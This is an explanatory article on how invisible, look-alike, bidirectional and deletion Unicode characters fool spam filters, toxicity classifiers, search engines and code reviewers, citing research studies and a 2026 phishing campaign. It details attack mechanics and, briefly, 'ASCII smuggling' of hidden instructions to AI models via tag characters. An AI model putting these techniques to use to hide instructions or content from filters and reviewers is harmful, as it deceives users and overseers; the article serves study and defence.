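# Hidden and look-alike characters in text: how they defeat automated moderation and document review, and how to defend against them

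## What a reader sees and what a filter reads

Hidden and look-alike characters change the stored character codes of a text without noticeably changing how it looks on screen. This matters because software now processes a great deal of text before a person reads it, or instead of a person reading it. Spam filters sort mail, moderation systems score comments for abuse, and lawyers train programs to find the documents that a client must hand over in a lawsuit. Nearly all of this software works on the stored codes rather than the shapes a person sees, so someone can use these characters to give a filter different text from what a person reads.

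### From the keyboard to the screen

When someone types the message "cash now", the computer stores each character as a number. Unicode, the common standard for text, assigns these numbers, called code points, which programmers write in base 16 after the prefix U+. The Latin letter a is U+0061. Unicode also covers other living scripts, many dead ones, emoji, mathematical signs and control characters, which have no shape of their own and tell software how to arrange the other characters. The version used in *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) had 143,859 characters, and *Unicode 18.0.0* (Unicode Consortium, 2026), a draft page for a newer version, lists 172,848. With so many characters, some inevitably look alike. For example, the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A's have different code points but look the same in most fonts.

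A computer must convert a code point to bytes before storing or sending it. The usual method is UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, cites a scan that found 97% of the ten million most visited websites using UTF-8 in 2021. UTF-8 keeps the 128 characters of the older ASCII standard as single bytes, so Latin a is the byte 61 in base 16. The Cyrillic letter а, U+0430, is too large for a single byte in UTF-8, so its eleven binary digits, 10000110000, are split across two. The first byte is 110 followed by the first five digits, and the second is 10 followed by the last six. The result is 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0 in base 16. Every ASCII byte begins with a binary 0 and every byte of a longer character begins with a 1, so the two letters cannot have a byte in common.

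Rendering turns the stored bytes into visible text. As Boucher describes it, the software reads the bytes as code points, looks up the characters, carries out the instructions of any control characters, and then draws each character's glyph, the shape the chosen font supplies for it. If the font has no glyph for a character, most systems draw a box or a question mark, which a reader would notice. But common fonts have a Cyrillic а, which normally looks just like the Latin one.

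| Version | On the screen | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin a | cash | U+0063 U+0061 U+0073 U+0068 | 63 61 73 68 |
| Cyrillic а | cаsh | U+0063 U+0430 U+0073 U+0068 | 63 D0 B0 73 68 |

### From the stored text to a verdict

A text filter usually does not render the text it checks. The simplest kind searches for exact matches to words or phrases on a blocklist. If "cash" is on the list, the program looks for the bytes 63 61 73 68 in that order. In the altered message, 63 is followed by D0 instead of 61, so the program finds no match. Ignoring capitals or adding a rule about word boundaries does not help. In *Block mail w/expression filter*, an undated support thread on the forum of the security company Sophos, an administrator lists four patterns for the word "bitcoin" that all failed to stop an extortion email, very likely because almost every word in it contained invisible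 characters.

Email adds another layer because subject lines can be encoded. In October 2025 the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, analyzed a phishing subject line that appeared in the inbox as "Your Password is About to Expire". The line was sent in Base64, which writes bytes as ordinary letters and digits, so a filter had to decode it first. The decoded text contained fourteen soft hyphens (U+00AD), with at least one in each of the six words. A soft hyphen marks where a word may break at the end of a line, and most mail programs do not show it in a subject line. A filter that decoded the line correctly and then searched for "password" would still have missed it.

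More capable filters use a classifier, a trained model that assigns text to a category such as toxic or relevant, instead of searching for strings. A single odd letter can still disrupt classification because of how the text is prepared for the model. A tokeniser cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, and the system replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. Early systems kept a dictionary of tokens, mostly whole words, and replaced everything outside it with the same "unknown" token. The model therefore received the same token for "cash" with a Cyrillic а as for a rare surname or a typo.

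Later tokenisers build their vocabulary from fragments of words. Byte Pair Encoding, a standard method, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. After enough rounds, a frequent word is one token and a rare word is several fragments. Many current tokenisers start from bytes, or fall back to bytes for characters outside their vocabulary, so they can represent any text as a sequence of the 256 possible bytes. The altered word is therefore no longer lost but split into fragments such as "c", "а" and "sh", though the exact split varies between tokenisers. The model's training data may have included each fragment in other text (the Cyrillic а in Russian, for instance), but seldom or never in this order.

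Whether the altered word becomes an unknown token or a series of wrong fragments, the classifier loses evidence. It learned in training to base its decisions on the embeddings of particular words, and it no longer receives the embedding of the word that matters. An unknown token removes the word entirely. With fragments, a large model can learn to work out the word from its context, but it will have seen few of these spellings in training. Boucher and colleagues expect that models which weigh each token against the others will also treat ordinary words differently when unknown tokens surround them, though the exact cause varies by model. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automatic fact-checkers, gives much the same account of unknown tokens and wrong fragments. In its experiments, the attack often altered the names and main verbs on which a claim depended.

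Microsoft (2026) was searching for mail that carried invisible instructions to AI systems when it found spam that used the same invisible characters to break up keywords. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* gives the example of "funding", written as "fun", an invisible character and "ding". That one insertion defeats a literal search and can also leave a tokeniser with fragments instead of a familiar token. Layers of defence still caught more than 99% of the messages. A mail system has other signals it can use when its text classifier is weakened.

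### What counts as imperceptible

Boucher and colleagues call a change to a text's encoding imperceptible if a rendering program that follows the standard draws exactly the same picture as before, or if the picture changes so subtly that an average reader with common fonts would not notice. An inserted zero-width space meets the first, stricter condition because it has no glyph and takes up no room. A look-alike letter may meet only the second, depending on the font and how closely the reader looks. Boucher and colleagues suggest comparing pictures of the two texts, with an image-recognition model or pixel by pixel, as a substitute for a human reader. In their own experiments, they used the glyphs of one widely available font, Unifont, to decide what was visible, and the Unicode Consortium's published tables to decide which characters looked alike.

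Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also requires that people not easily notice an attack, but treats human checks as too slow and expensive. Instead, it limits the kinds of change an attacker may make, to keep the meaning roughly intact, and the distance between the original text and the altered one. A sentence with a word replaced by a synonym can pass this test but would fail the definition in *Bad Characters*, because anyone comparing the two versions would see different words.

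Comparison with older methods shows the difference most clearly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, describes DeepWordBug, a program that substitutes, deletes or inserts letters, or swaps neighbouring ones. TextBugger, another program in the survey, can also put a space inside a word or use a visually similar character. "Csah now" may well get past a blocklist, but a moderator who sees it will notice the apparent mistake. Paraphrasing the message as "money today" avoids both the blocked words and the misspelling, but it slightly changes the meaning, and Boucher and colleagues point out that machine-made paraphrases often read oddly. An imperceptible alteration leaves the visible wording unchanged, so the recipient of "cаsh now" reads the message the sender meant, and a moderator looking at the screen sees nothing unusual.

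### The attacker and the budget

How much does an attacker need to know? Very little, on the usual assumption in this field. A black-box attack is one by somebody who sees a model's outputs but not its inner workings, which is roughly the position of anyone with access to a commercial moderation service. In the notation of *Bad Characters*, the model is a function f and the original text is x. The attacker looks for an alteration p such that

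f(p(x)) ≠ f(x), with dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b.

The attack must change the verdict while keeping the altered text within a distance b of the original. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is the number of alterations the attacker may make to one text. Boucher and colleagues tested budgets from zero to five, counting each invisible character, look-alike letter, reordering or deletion as one alteration, even though a reordering took ten inserted characters and a deletion took two. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer, f(p(x)) = t, or try to slow the model down without changing its answers.

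The authors used differential evolution, a trial-and-error search method, to find a good alteration without seeing inside the model. It starts with a set of random placements, mixes them to make new candidates, submits these to the model, and keeps a new candidate whenever it does at least as well as the old one. *Fact-Saboteurs* used the same method under the same kind of budget to search for the placement that gave the correct verdict the lowest score.

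This assumes that the attacker can query the model as often as he likes, which favors him. Someone posting to a live platform learns only whether the post stayed up, and may lose his account in the process. But Boucher reports that careful search is often unnecessary. When he tried random alterations by hand, the first or second tended to succeed, especially against classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs.

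He also argues that making more alterations effectively does not make them easier for a reader to notice. People begin to see noise in a photograph when there is enough of it, but a thousand invisible characters are as invisible as one, and the title of *Bad Characters* contains exactly a thousand to demonstrate this. The argument is right for invisible characters but less convincing for letters that are only nearly identical, because each replacement gives the reader another chance to notice. It also applies only to human readers. A program that counts code points would easily detect a thousand invisible characters in a title, so making many alterations may expose the attack to a defender who checks for them. An attacker does not need many, since three were enough to break most models in the experiments of Boucher and colleagues.

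### Where the alterations enter

Each kind of alteration exploits a rendering step that the filter skips. An invisible character is a valid character that draws nothing. Between two words, it adds an unfamiliar token to the model's input, and inside a word it can also split the word into shorter ones. A look-alike character, or homoglyph, has a glyph identical or nearly identical to another character's, like the Cyrillic а above. Direction controls, which exist for text that mixes scripts such as English and Arabic, change the order in which neighbouring characters appear. The filter receives the characters in their stored order, which the attacker can scramble. Deletion controls such as the backspace remove a neighbouring character from the displayed text, but the model still processes that character.

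Those are the four kinds in *Bad Characters*. Fonts can also deceive, because a document can embed its own font, and the font's maker chooses which shape appears for each code point. The stored text may then consist entirely of ordinary letters that spell something different from what the reader sees. Several of these tricks fail if a program first normalises the text, which means rewriting it in a standard form.

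### Early history

The earliest look-alike attack that Boucher and colleagues found was aimed at people. In July 2000, as Techdirt's *Fake PayPal* (2000) reported at the time, someone registered the domain PayPai.com and wrote to PayPal's customers that a large sum of money was waiting for them. In the link, the name ended in a capital I, which in many fonts of the day looked the same as a small l, and the site collected passwords. Half a year later, in *Apparent spam scam using Paypal* (2001), PayPal's Vince Sollitto called the site "infamous" and perhaps the best known of its kind. Spammers also had reason to use the trick against filters. In 2012 a user of Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, filed a bug report titled *Spam filter bypass using homograph letters* and attached two copies of one message about money. The filter caught the plain copy as spam and passed the one with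 look-alike letters. Virus Bulletin's *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam* (2014) describes a phishing mail that used a direction control to disguise its text. In 2018 SpamAssassin's developers discussed how to handle zero-width characters, which had turned up in sextortion scams (mails that threaten to expose the recipient's sexual secrets). Late that year, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security firm Avanan found phishing mail that used zero-width characters to hide malicious links from Microsoft's Office 365.

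So the engineers who built spam filters knew these tricks, although Boucher and colleagues say the tricks were never a main concern. Language-model researchers took them up late, with two papers in 2021. *Fall of Giants*, from April, lists 24 troublesome characters, and its authors believed they were the first to study zero-width characters as an attack on machine learning. *Bad Characters* followed in June and covered a wider set of four tricks. By then companies were using trained models to translate text, enforce copyright and filter hate speech, and far more people had a reason to fool them.

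## Invisible characters and characters that control display

Most invisible and display-control characters exist because some writing system needs them, and a few are left over from older machines. They are hard to ban because a rule that rejected every message containing an invisible character would also reject ordinary Persian and many emoji.

### Characters that draw nothing

The zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break. Thai and Khmer writers do not put spaces between words, so a program that cannot recognise the words needs a mark like this to lay out a paragraph.

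The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models cope with altered program code, uses it as an attack character, but Persian writers type it routinely. Persian letters connect to their neighbours, yet some prefixes and endings must be separated from the rest of the word without a full space. In *mi-khāham* ("I want"), for example, a non-joiner follows *mi*. It is also necessary in Indic scripts. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, two consecutive consonants often merge into a single shape. A non-joiner between them prevents this, while the zero-width joiner, U+200D, signals that the first consonant should take a shortened form.

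The joiner also combines several emoji into one. The family emoji of a man, woman and girl is made of three emoji with two joiners between them, five code points in total. Software that drops the joiners shows three separate emoji.

Soft hyphens, which broke up the phishing subject line described above, help typesetters fit long words into narrow columns. Using them to disguise words in the body of a message is risky, because the program may break an altered word at the end of a line and display the hyphen.

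Unicode also has 256 variation selectors, each of which picks a version of the visible character before it. The heart at U+2764 can appear as a plain black sign or a red emoji depending on the selector after it, and other selectors let Japanese writers choose the right form of a character in a family name. A Latin letter such as d has no alternative versions, so a selector after it normally changes nothing on the screen but remains in the stored text.

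The tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, include an invisible copy of printable ASCII. Each copy's code point is the original's plus hexadecimal E0000, so U+E0041 corresponds to capital A, U+0041. Unicode's designers meant them to label the language of a passage, a use that Microsoft describes as largely deprecated. Their one remaining common use is in the emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. The Welsh flag, for example, is a black flag, U+1F3F4, followed by five tag letters that spell "gbwls" and a closing tag, seven code points in all. Because tag letters can spell whole sentences, security researchers also use them to hide instructions to AI models in text that looks harmless to a person, a technique they call ASCII smuggling.

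Whether any of these characters is invisible depends on the font. Boucher and colleagues point out that a font's designer could make a zero-width space appear as its code point number. In practice, common fonts display the characters as Unicode intends. The characters also have to remain in the text when it is sent. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, tested this by sending altered texts over SMS and RCS, the newer messaging standard. The invisible characters arrived intact, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

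### One tag character inside "funding"

In the spam that Microsoft found, a tag space (U+E0020), the invisible copy of the ordinary space, split the word "funding". UTF-8 needs four bytes for this character, as it does for any code point above U+FFFF, so the altered word has eight code points and eleven bytes instead of seven of each.

| Version | On the screen | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
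| Plain | funding | U+0066 U+0075 U+006E U+0064 U+0069 U+006E U+0067 | 66 75 6E 64 69 6E 67 |
| With a tag space | funding | U+0066 U+0075 U+006E U+E0020 U+0064 U+0069 U+006E U+0067 | 66 75 6E F3 A0 80 A0 64 69 6E 67 |

A literal search for "funding" matches the first three bytes, but the next byte is F3 instead of 64 (the letter d), so the search finds no match. Adding the altered spelling to the blocklist would help only until the sender moved the hidden character. The word has six gaps between its letters, and there are 95 tag copies of printable ASCII characters, so inserting one tag character can produce 570 spellings that look the same.

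A tokeniser whose vocabulary contains only whole words treats the altered word as unknown. One that falls back on bytes might split it into "fun", four tokens for the four bytes of the tag space, and "ding", whereas the plain word may well be a single token. If an earlier step has removed the invisible character, the tokeniser receives "funding" and the trick has no effect. Microsoft lists such outcomes as possibilities and did not measure how often each occurs.

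In a translation example from *Bad Characters*, the model's output shows which fragments it received. Boucher and colleagues gave an English-to-French model the sentence "And I think about my father", which it translated perfectly. They then put a zero-width joiner after the first letter of "about", which left "bout" as a separate fragment. The translation now meant something like "I think it's the end of the road for my father" and contained *bout*, the French word for an end. Another version had a zero-width space after "fat" in "father", and the translation mentioned *masse adipeuse*, fatty tissue. With five invisible characters in the sentence, the model produced little more than the French word for "and" over and over. Similarly, a spam classifier that receives "fun" and "ding" instead of "funding" gets two harmless words in place of one that suggests a loan offer.

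Search engines have had the same trouble, since an index also depends on matching stored text. When Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life", they got about 990 million results. Before they reported the problem, the same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners in it returned none. *Boosting Big Brother*, by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, showed that unusual encodings could also be used to control which results appeared for particular queries on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine.

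### The email campaign of 2026

Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) published the "funding" example for Microsoft on 3 September in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, which describes a phishing campaign. Microsoft (2021) had already described phishing emails that split keywords with invisible characters in the subject line or body. The 2026 campaign was new in its use of tag characters and its volume.

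The rule with which Microsoft's engineers were hunting for hidden AI instructions at first flagged any message with a tag character, and it kept flagging harmless mail that turned out to contain the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. Once they had excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers who were testing or forwarding such messages. On 8 February 2026 the rule flagged roughly 21,000 messages. The next day it flagged more than 1.3 million, about sixty times as many. (A caption in the same post puts the earlier level in the low thousands, which does not quite fit the figure for 8 February.)

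According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails*, a filter would see a long string of characters in the middle of "funding". But in the messages Microsoft examined, the senders used a single character for each split and hid no instructions.

The daily count passed 2.3 million on 11 February and peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The Next Web reported the peak as the number of messages "a weekday", which overstates the campaign as a whole. Weekday volumes in the first phase ranged from 1 million to that peak, and by late March they had fallen by roughly 80%. Almost no messages were sent on weekends. The count dropped sharply after 15 May, though a small number of messages continued until mid-June.

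The campaign continued after that drop, but the senders had largely stopped using tag characters. The security firm Fortra had documented the same operation earlier, when it was sending phishing emails about US government loans for small businesses.

The senders used disposable domains with names such as guardiangrowthfunding and digitalcapitalboost. Microsoft counted 148 of them on 9 February, and mail from domains of this type made up roughly 96% of everything the rule flagged. The 20 busiest names were combinations of only 28 words. Even the busiest domain sent only about 30,000 of that day's 1.3 million messages, so blocking domains one at a time would have achieved little. The senders also relayed their mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, so it arrived from servers with a good reputation. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system classifies a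 message the same way with or without invisible characters, but its platform had still relayed this mail.

According to Microsoft, over 99% of the messages triggered at least one check that did not depend on the tag characters. These included reputation checks on the sender, sending address and links, sender authentication, and trained spam classifiers. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported that these checks had blocked the messages, but Microsoft described the messages as "flagged", which does not necessarily mean that all of them were blocked.

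The Next Web concluded that the campaign had failed. It mostly did fail against Microsoft's customers, though this is Microsoft's measurement of its own product, and 1% of the peak day's messages would still be nearly 24,000. The senders kept using the trick for three months, so either it cost them almost nothing or it worked against another company's filter.

Keyword rules are vulnerable to campaigns like this one, because anyone can automatically insert one character into each word. Filters with several layers fare better, but email is a favourable case because they can check more than the wording. A moderator of anonymous comments has much less other evidence, and a lawyer searching a client's files has to rely mainly on the words.

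Using tag characters also made the messages easier to find. They hardly ever occur in ordinary mail except in three flag emoji, so their presence is strong evidence that something is wrong. Zero-width joiners would have been less conspicuous because many emoji contain them.

### Direction controls

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. When a sentence mixes them with English, software stores the characters in reading order and uses a published set of rules, the Bidirectional (Bidi) Algorithm, to position them on the screen. The algorithm sometimes misplaces characters, such as punctuation between two scripts, and a writer can correct the result with direction controls. An isolate sets the direction of a passage without affecting the text around it. The right-to-left override, U+202E, forces every character after it to run from right to left, including digits and Latin letters.

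Boucher and colleagues demonstrate this with a payment instruction. The stored text is "Send money to account", followed by the override and the digits 4321. Software displays those digits from right to left, so the reader sees "Send money to account 1234". A translation model processes the characters in their stored order, and its French output was "Envoyer de l'argent au compte 4321". A person who approved the English text on the screen would have approved a different account from the one in the translation.

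Removing the invisible character would repair "funding" but not this text. A program that deletes only the override gets 4321, which is still the wrong number, and also removes the evidence of tampering.

An override reverses a whole run of characters. Isolates allow finer shuffling, because software moves everything inside an isolate as one block. If two left-to-right isolates, the first containing "abc" and the second "def", sit inside a right-to-left isolate, the reader sees "def" and then "abc", with the letters within each block in their normal order. An attacker who nests isolates can store a text in almost any order and still have it look right. Boucher and colleagues published a construction that takes a string of n characters and produces 2^(n−1) stored orders that all look the same on screen.

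One way to get this number is to build the stored order of 1234 one character at a time, starting with the 1. The 2 can go before or after it in storage, since controls can swap the two on the screen. The 3 can then go before or after that pair, and the 4 before or after the three digits already in place. Three digits with two choices each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stored orders: 1234, 2134, 3124, 3214, 4123, 4213, 4312 and 4321. For n characters there are n−1 such choices, so a string of ten different characters has at least 512 stored orders with the same appearance. A string of twenty has at least 524,288, too many for a blocklist to usefully contain.

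Each control scrambles the text and also adds an unfamiliar invisible character to a trained model's input. The font doesn't affect the order of the characters, which the Bidi Algorithm alone decides. But programs handle unusual combinations of controls differently, so a disguise that works in one application may fail in another. Boucher and colleagues tested theirs in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based.

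Criminals used right-to-left overrides in file names well before anyone tried them on language models. A file name stored as "photo", an override and "gpj.exe" appears as "photoexe.jpg". It looks like a picture, but the stored name ends in .exe, the extension for a Windows program. Attackers have emailed malware disguised this way to get people to open it.

### Deletion controls

Backspace (U+0008), delete (U+007F) and carriage return (U+000D) are ASCII characters that date back to machines that printed on paper. A backspace moved the printing position back one character, and a carriage return moved it to the start of the line. On a text terminal, the characters that follow either one replace those already there. In an example from Boucher and colleagues, "Hello" followed by a carriage return and "Goodbye World" appears as just "Goodbye World".

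To disguise an insult, an attacker adds a junk letter and then a backspace that removes it from view. In one example from *Bad Characters*, the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" contained five such pairs, so that "fool" reached the model with a v, a J and two backspaces in the middle of it. The toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. (How often such attacks succeed is a matter for the section on experiments.)

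Copying and pasting usually defeats this attack, because most systems copy only the text that remains after deletion, without the junk letters and backspaces. The filter then receives an ordinary insult. To avoid this, the attacker has to send the stored characters directly, for instance with a program that submits text to a moderation service. The attack also works only if the reader's software carries out the backspaces, because software that ignores them would show the junk letters.

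The attacker therefore depends on every program between the keyboard and the reader's screen to preserve the hidden characters, which limits the characters that will work. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* used only invisible and look-alike characters in its imperceptible attacks, after confirming that both reached real phones. Direction controls survive copying and pasting better than deletion controls because most browsers, editors and operating systems preserve them, which matters a good deal when the text is program code.

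### Trojan Source

*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) describes how attackers can use direction controls to deceive people who review program code. Careful software projects have a second programmer read each change before accepting it. This reviewer sees the code as the screen displays it, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the machine, reads the characters in their stored order. The attacker wants the machine to follow the true text while the reviewer sees something innocent. This reverses the attack on moderation, where the attacker wants a person to read the true message and the software to miss it.

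Most programming languages reject stray control characters among their commands but accept almost anything inside a comment (a note to human readers) or a string (text the program handles as data). The Bidi Algorithm ignores where a comment or string ends, so a direction control inside one can make later characters appear to be inside it too, or make its contents appear to be outside.

A simplified version of the Python example shows how this works. Three quotation marks open the note at the top of a function, and three more close it. [RLI] stands for the invisible right-to-left isolate.

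| Version | Line of code |
|---|---|
| Stored | `''' Subtract the amount, then [RLI] ''' ;return` |
| On the screen | `''' Subtract the amount, then return; '''` |

On the screen, the word "return" appears inside the note, so a reviewer will read it as part of the explanation. In the stored order, the note closes before "return", so the word is a command that ends the function before the next line can take any money out. In Boucher and Anderson's version, Alice's account holds 100 and the program appears to subtract 50, but the balance stays at 100.

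In a variant in C, the reviewer sees a line that tests whether the user is an administrator, but the whole test is inside a comment, so the program prints "You are an admin" for every user. In a JavaScript variant, a string includes what looks like a comment after it, so two strings that look identical are not equal when the program compares them.

These attacks worked in all twelve languages that Boucher and Anderson tried, including Java, Python and Rust. Only Solidity, a language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, already had any protection. Its compiler rejected overrides but accepted isolates, which were enough for the attack. Invisible characters in function names were much less successful because almost every compiler already rejected them. After publication, though, other programmers suggested using an invisible character to split the pair of symbols that closes a comment,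 so that the comment silently continues over the code below.

Direction controls survive copying, so an attacker would not need access to the target's code. They could post a useful-looking example on a question-and-answer site and wait for a programmer to paste it into a product.

Boucher and Anderson sent their first warnings on 25 July 2021 and gave vendors 99 days before publishing. They contacted nineteen organisations, all of which confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a fix. Eleven of the nineteen had programmes that pay for reports of security flaws, and five of those paid, at an average of $2,246. They found that recipients tended to close reports quickly if the problem did not resemble a familiar kind of vulnerability.

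The vendors who acted disagreed about where the fix belonged. The Rust team made its compiler stop with an error. The developers of GCC, a widely used C compiler, added a warning that is on by default. The developers of LLVM, the project behind the rival compiler Clang, put their check in a separate tool to avoid slowing the compiler down, and the Java team considered it a problem for code editors. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, added a warning banner, and the editor Visual Studio Code began displaying the controls as visible symbols.

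There is little evidence that anyone had used the attack before it became public. GitHub searched over a billion code changes from January to mid-October 2021 for controls that open a passage and never close it. It found 7,444 matching changes, and 98.8% of the results were false alarms, such as badly formed text in right-to-left languages or controls at the start of file paths. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript, programs that generate deceptive file names, and a security tool's demonstration of the danger. The Rust project searched every package ever submitted to its public collection and found no attack.

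TechTarget reported critics' complaints that earlier research had covered much of this and that programmers had known for years how to hide code. The criticism is partly supported by an older discussion of a similar trick among Go developers, which Boucher and Anderson later found and which had not led to a fix. But even if the idea was well known, none of the twelve languages had a complete defence against it.

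In *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson (2023) advise language designers to forbid comments and strings that open a direction control without closing it. Programmers could still write comments in Arabic or Hebrew, but the reordering could not affect the surrounding code. The rule is of little use to a text filter, because the attack on code has to cross the boundary of a comment or string, and a message has no such boundary. If an attacker puts 4321 inside a right-to-left override and closes it properly, the reader still sees 1234.

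## Look-alike characters

Look-alikes disguise a word without adding anything invisible, and many of them are letters that millions of people type every day in another language.

### One shape, several code points

Unicode gives separate code points to characters that share a shape, such as the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capitals that look like B. Their lowercase forms are b, β and в. If the three capitals shared one code point, there would be no reliable way to determine which alphabet each letter belonged to when converting names to lowercase or sorting them. Older national standards also kept the alphabets apart, so separate code points let software convert old files to Unicode and back without loss.

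Whether two characters look alike depends on the font. Designers usually give the Cyrillic а the same outline as the Latin a, so the two look identical when they come from the same font. If the chosen font has no Cyrillic, the software takes the letter from another font, and a difference in width or weight may show. The capital I and small l used in the PayPal fraud look the same in many plain fonts, but have different serifs in a typical book font.

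### From identical letters to he110

Substitutions range from letters that nobody could tell apart to spellings that nobody could miss.

| Kind | Ordinary text | Altered text | Change on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical letter | a (U+0061) | а (U+0430) | None in most fonts |
| Near match | h (U+0068) | һ (U+04BB) | Little or none |
| Near match | i (U+0069) | ı (U+0131) | The dot disappears |
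| Decorative letter | a (U+0061) | 𝐚 (U+1D41A) | The letter is bold |
| Accented letters | Thank you | Ťĥâňk ýôŭ | Most letters gain a mark |
| Plain substitution | hello | he110 | Digits replace three letters |

The two near matches come from *Hijacking Text Heritage* by Dilworth (2026), who wants to hide writers from programs that recognise an author by style.

A change that a reader can see does not always affect a program. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) found that the tokeniser of BERT, a widely used language model, strips accents and so turned "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". Accents are therefore a poor choice for an attacker, since a moderator notices them and the model may never receive them. Digits that replace letters, as in "he110" for "hello", do reach the model, and a program that searches for foreign letters will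 miss them because they are ordinary ASCII characters.

### How to find look-alikes

The quickest source of look-alike pairs is the confusables list, the Unicode Consortium's table of characters that readers may mistake for one another. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, count 1,861 entries that map to an ASCII character.

The other method is to compare pictures. Boucher and colleagues drew the glyphs of a font, ran the pictures through an image-recognition model and clustered those with similar outputs. Seth and colleagues did something similar with 12,287 characters from more than 100 scripts. They drew each character in black on a white square and converted the picture to a list of numbers. A program can then rank all the other characters by how close their numbers are to those of any given letter.

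They tried several ways of producing the numbers and judged the results themselves on 400 pairs of altered words. The simplest method, which just lists the pixels, did best, winning 73% of its comparisons. CLIP, a large image model, won 66%, and two other image models won 41% and 23%. They later added TrOCR, an OCR model, which performed about as well as the pixel method and CLIP. It also found candidates that a pixel comparison would rank low, such as mirror images of letters, or the degree sign for a capital O.

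### How much alteration a reader can take

A disguised word is useful to its sender only if people can still read it. Earlier researchers had mostly guessed how much a word could be altered and remain readable, for instance by allowing one or two changed characters per text. Seth and colleagues set out to measure this and published their data as LEGIT, short for "legibility tests".

The researchers took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters. In the first round, a program replaced an average of about half the letters in a word with characters typically ranked around 25th as look-alikes. The researchers showed 150 paid workers two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original. The workers could prefer either version, call both equally legible, or call neither legible. The researchers made the choices harder in two further rounds. They collected 30,320 judgements.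 Three workers judged each pair in the test portion. All three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs and two agreed on another 43.6%. The researchers discarded the rest.

The workers reported whether they could read each word but did not have to write it down, so some may have confidently misread it. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words for this reason. For example, "ban" is a bad disguise for "man", but it looks fine to somebody who never saw the original. However, the words appeared without a sentence around them. Context helps people read altered words, as it helps Arabic readers follow text written without its dots, so people can probably cope with more alteration than these results indicate.

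The study found no simple limit beyond which words become illegible. A formula that used only the share of letters replaced and the rank of the replacements correctly classified 68% of the test words, compared with 51% for a program that labelled every word "legible". Legibility also depends on which letters are replaced and which characters replace them.

Seth and colleagues then trained models to predict the workers' judgements and scored them mainly by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the words the model calls legible that people did find legible. Recall is the share of all the legible words that the model finds. The formula is

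F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

ByT5, a language model that takes in bytes instead of larger tokens, identified legible words with a precision of 0.872 and a recall of 0.909, for an F1 of 0.89. For comparison, a program that calls every word legible has a precision of 0.512 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.68.

| Model | Input | F1 | Accuracy at choosing the more legible version |
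|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | None | 0.677 | 0.500 |
| Comparison of pixels | Pictures | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| ByT5 (small version) | Bytes | 0.890 | 0.762 |
| TrOCR, trained on both tasks | Pictures | 0.905 | 0.858 |

ByT5's score is surprising because the model receives no images of letters. The researchers suggest that it learned some visual similarities from web pages where people had typed 0 for O. But ByT5 was worse than a plain pixel comparison at choosing the more legible of two versions. Even TrOCR's F1 fell to 0.726 on words with more than 40% of their letters changed.

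These models also had the original word to compare with the altered one. An attacker choosing a disguise has both words, but a moderator has only the disguised one. When Seth and colleagues asked GPT-3 to recover 1,000 altered words that people had marked as legible, it recovered fewer as the share of changed letters grew. GPT-3 also did worse on these words than on words altered by VIPER, an older program that does not check for legibility. LEGIT's alterations also reduced a toxicity classifier's performance more than VIPER's did. GPT-3 is several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

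### Disguising the words that matter

A classifier's decision often depends on a few words, so an attacker need not alter every word. *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024* (Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams, 2024) describes an attack that first finds those few words and then disguises them.

To find the words that most affect the classifier's score, the program blanks out one word at a time and records how far the score falls. Suppose a classifier gives "Breaking news: mayor resigns" a score of 0.90 for being a rumour. Blanking out "breaking" lowers the score to 0.55, blanking out "news" lowers it to 0.80, and blanking out either of the other words barely changes it. The program therefore starts with "breaking". It makes up to 50 versions of the word with look-alikes in random positions and tries the ones with the fewest changes first. If a version changes the verdict, the program stops. Otherwise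 it keeps the version that lowered the score most and moves on to "news". Roadhouse and colleagues give a rumour-detection example in which the program altered "breaking" against all three classifiers.

The ranking step came from earlier attacks that replaced important words with other words. In 2022, *Fact-Saboteurs* tested that approach and look-alikes separately on a system that checks claims against Wikipedia, using differential evolution instead of ranking to place the look-alikes. The attacker altered the evidence, not the claim. Before the attack, the system gave the right verdict on 89.0% of the claims that the evidence supported and 71.2% of those it refuted. Ranked word replacement reduced these figures to 50.7% and 59.7%. Look-alikes, with at most five changes per sentence and five altered sentences per claim, reduced them to 39.6% and 50.3%. Of the verdicts that changed, 83.6%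 became "not enough info", which would suit an attacker who wanted to hide a fact. But the attack worked only when the altered sentences replaced the originals, so the attacker would need to edit the source.

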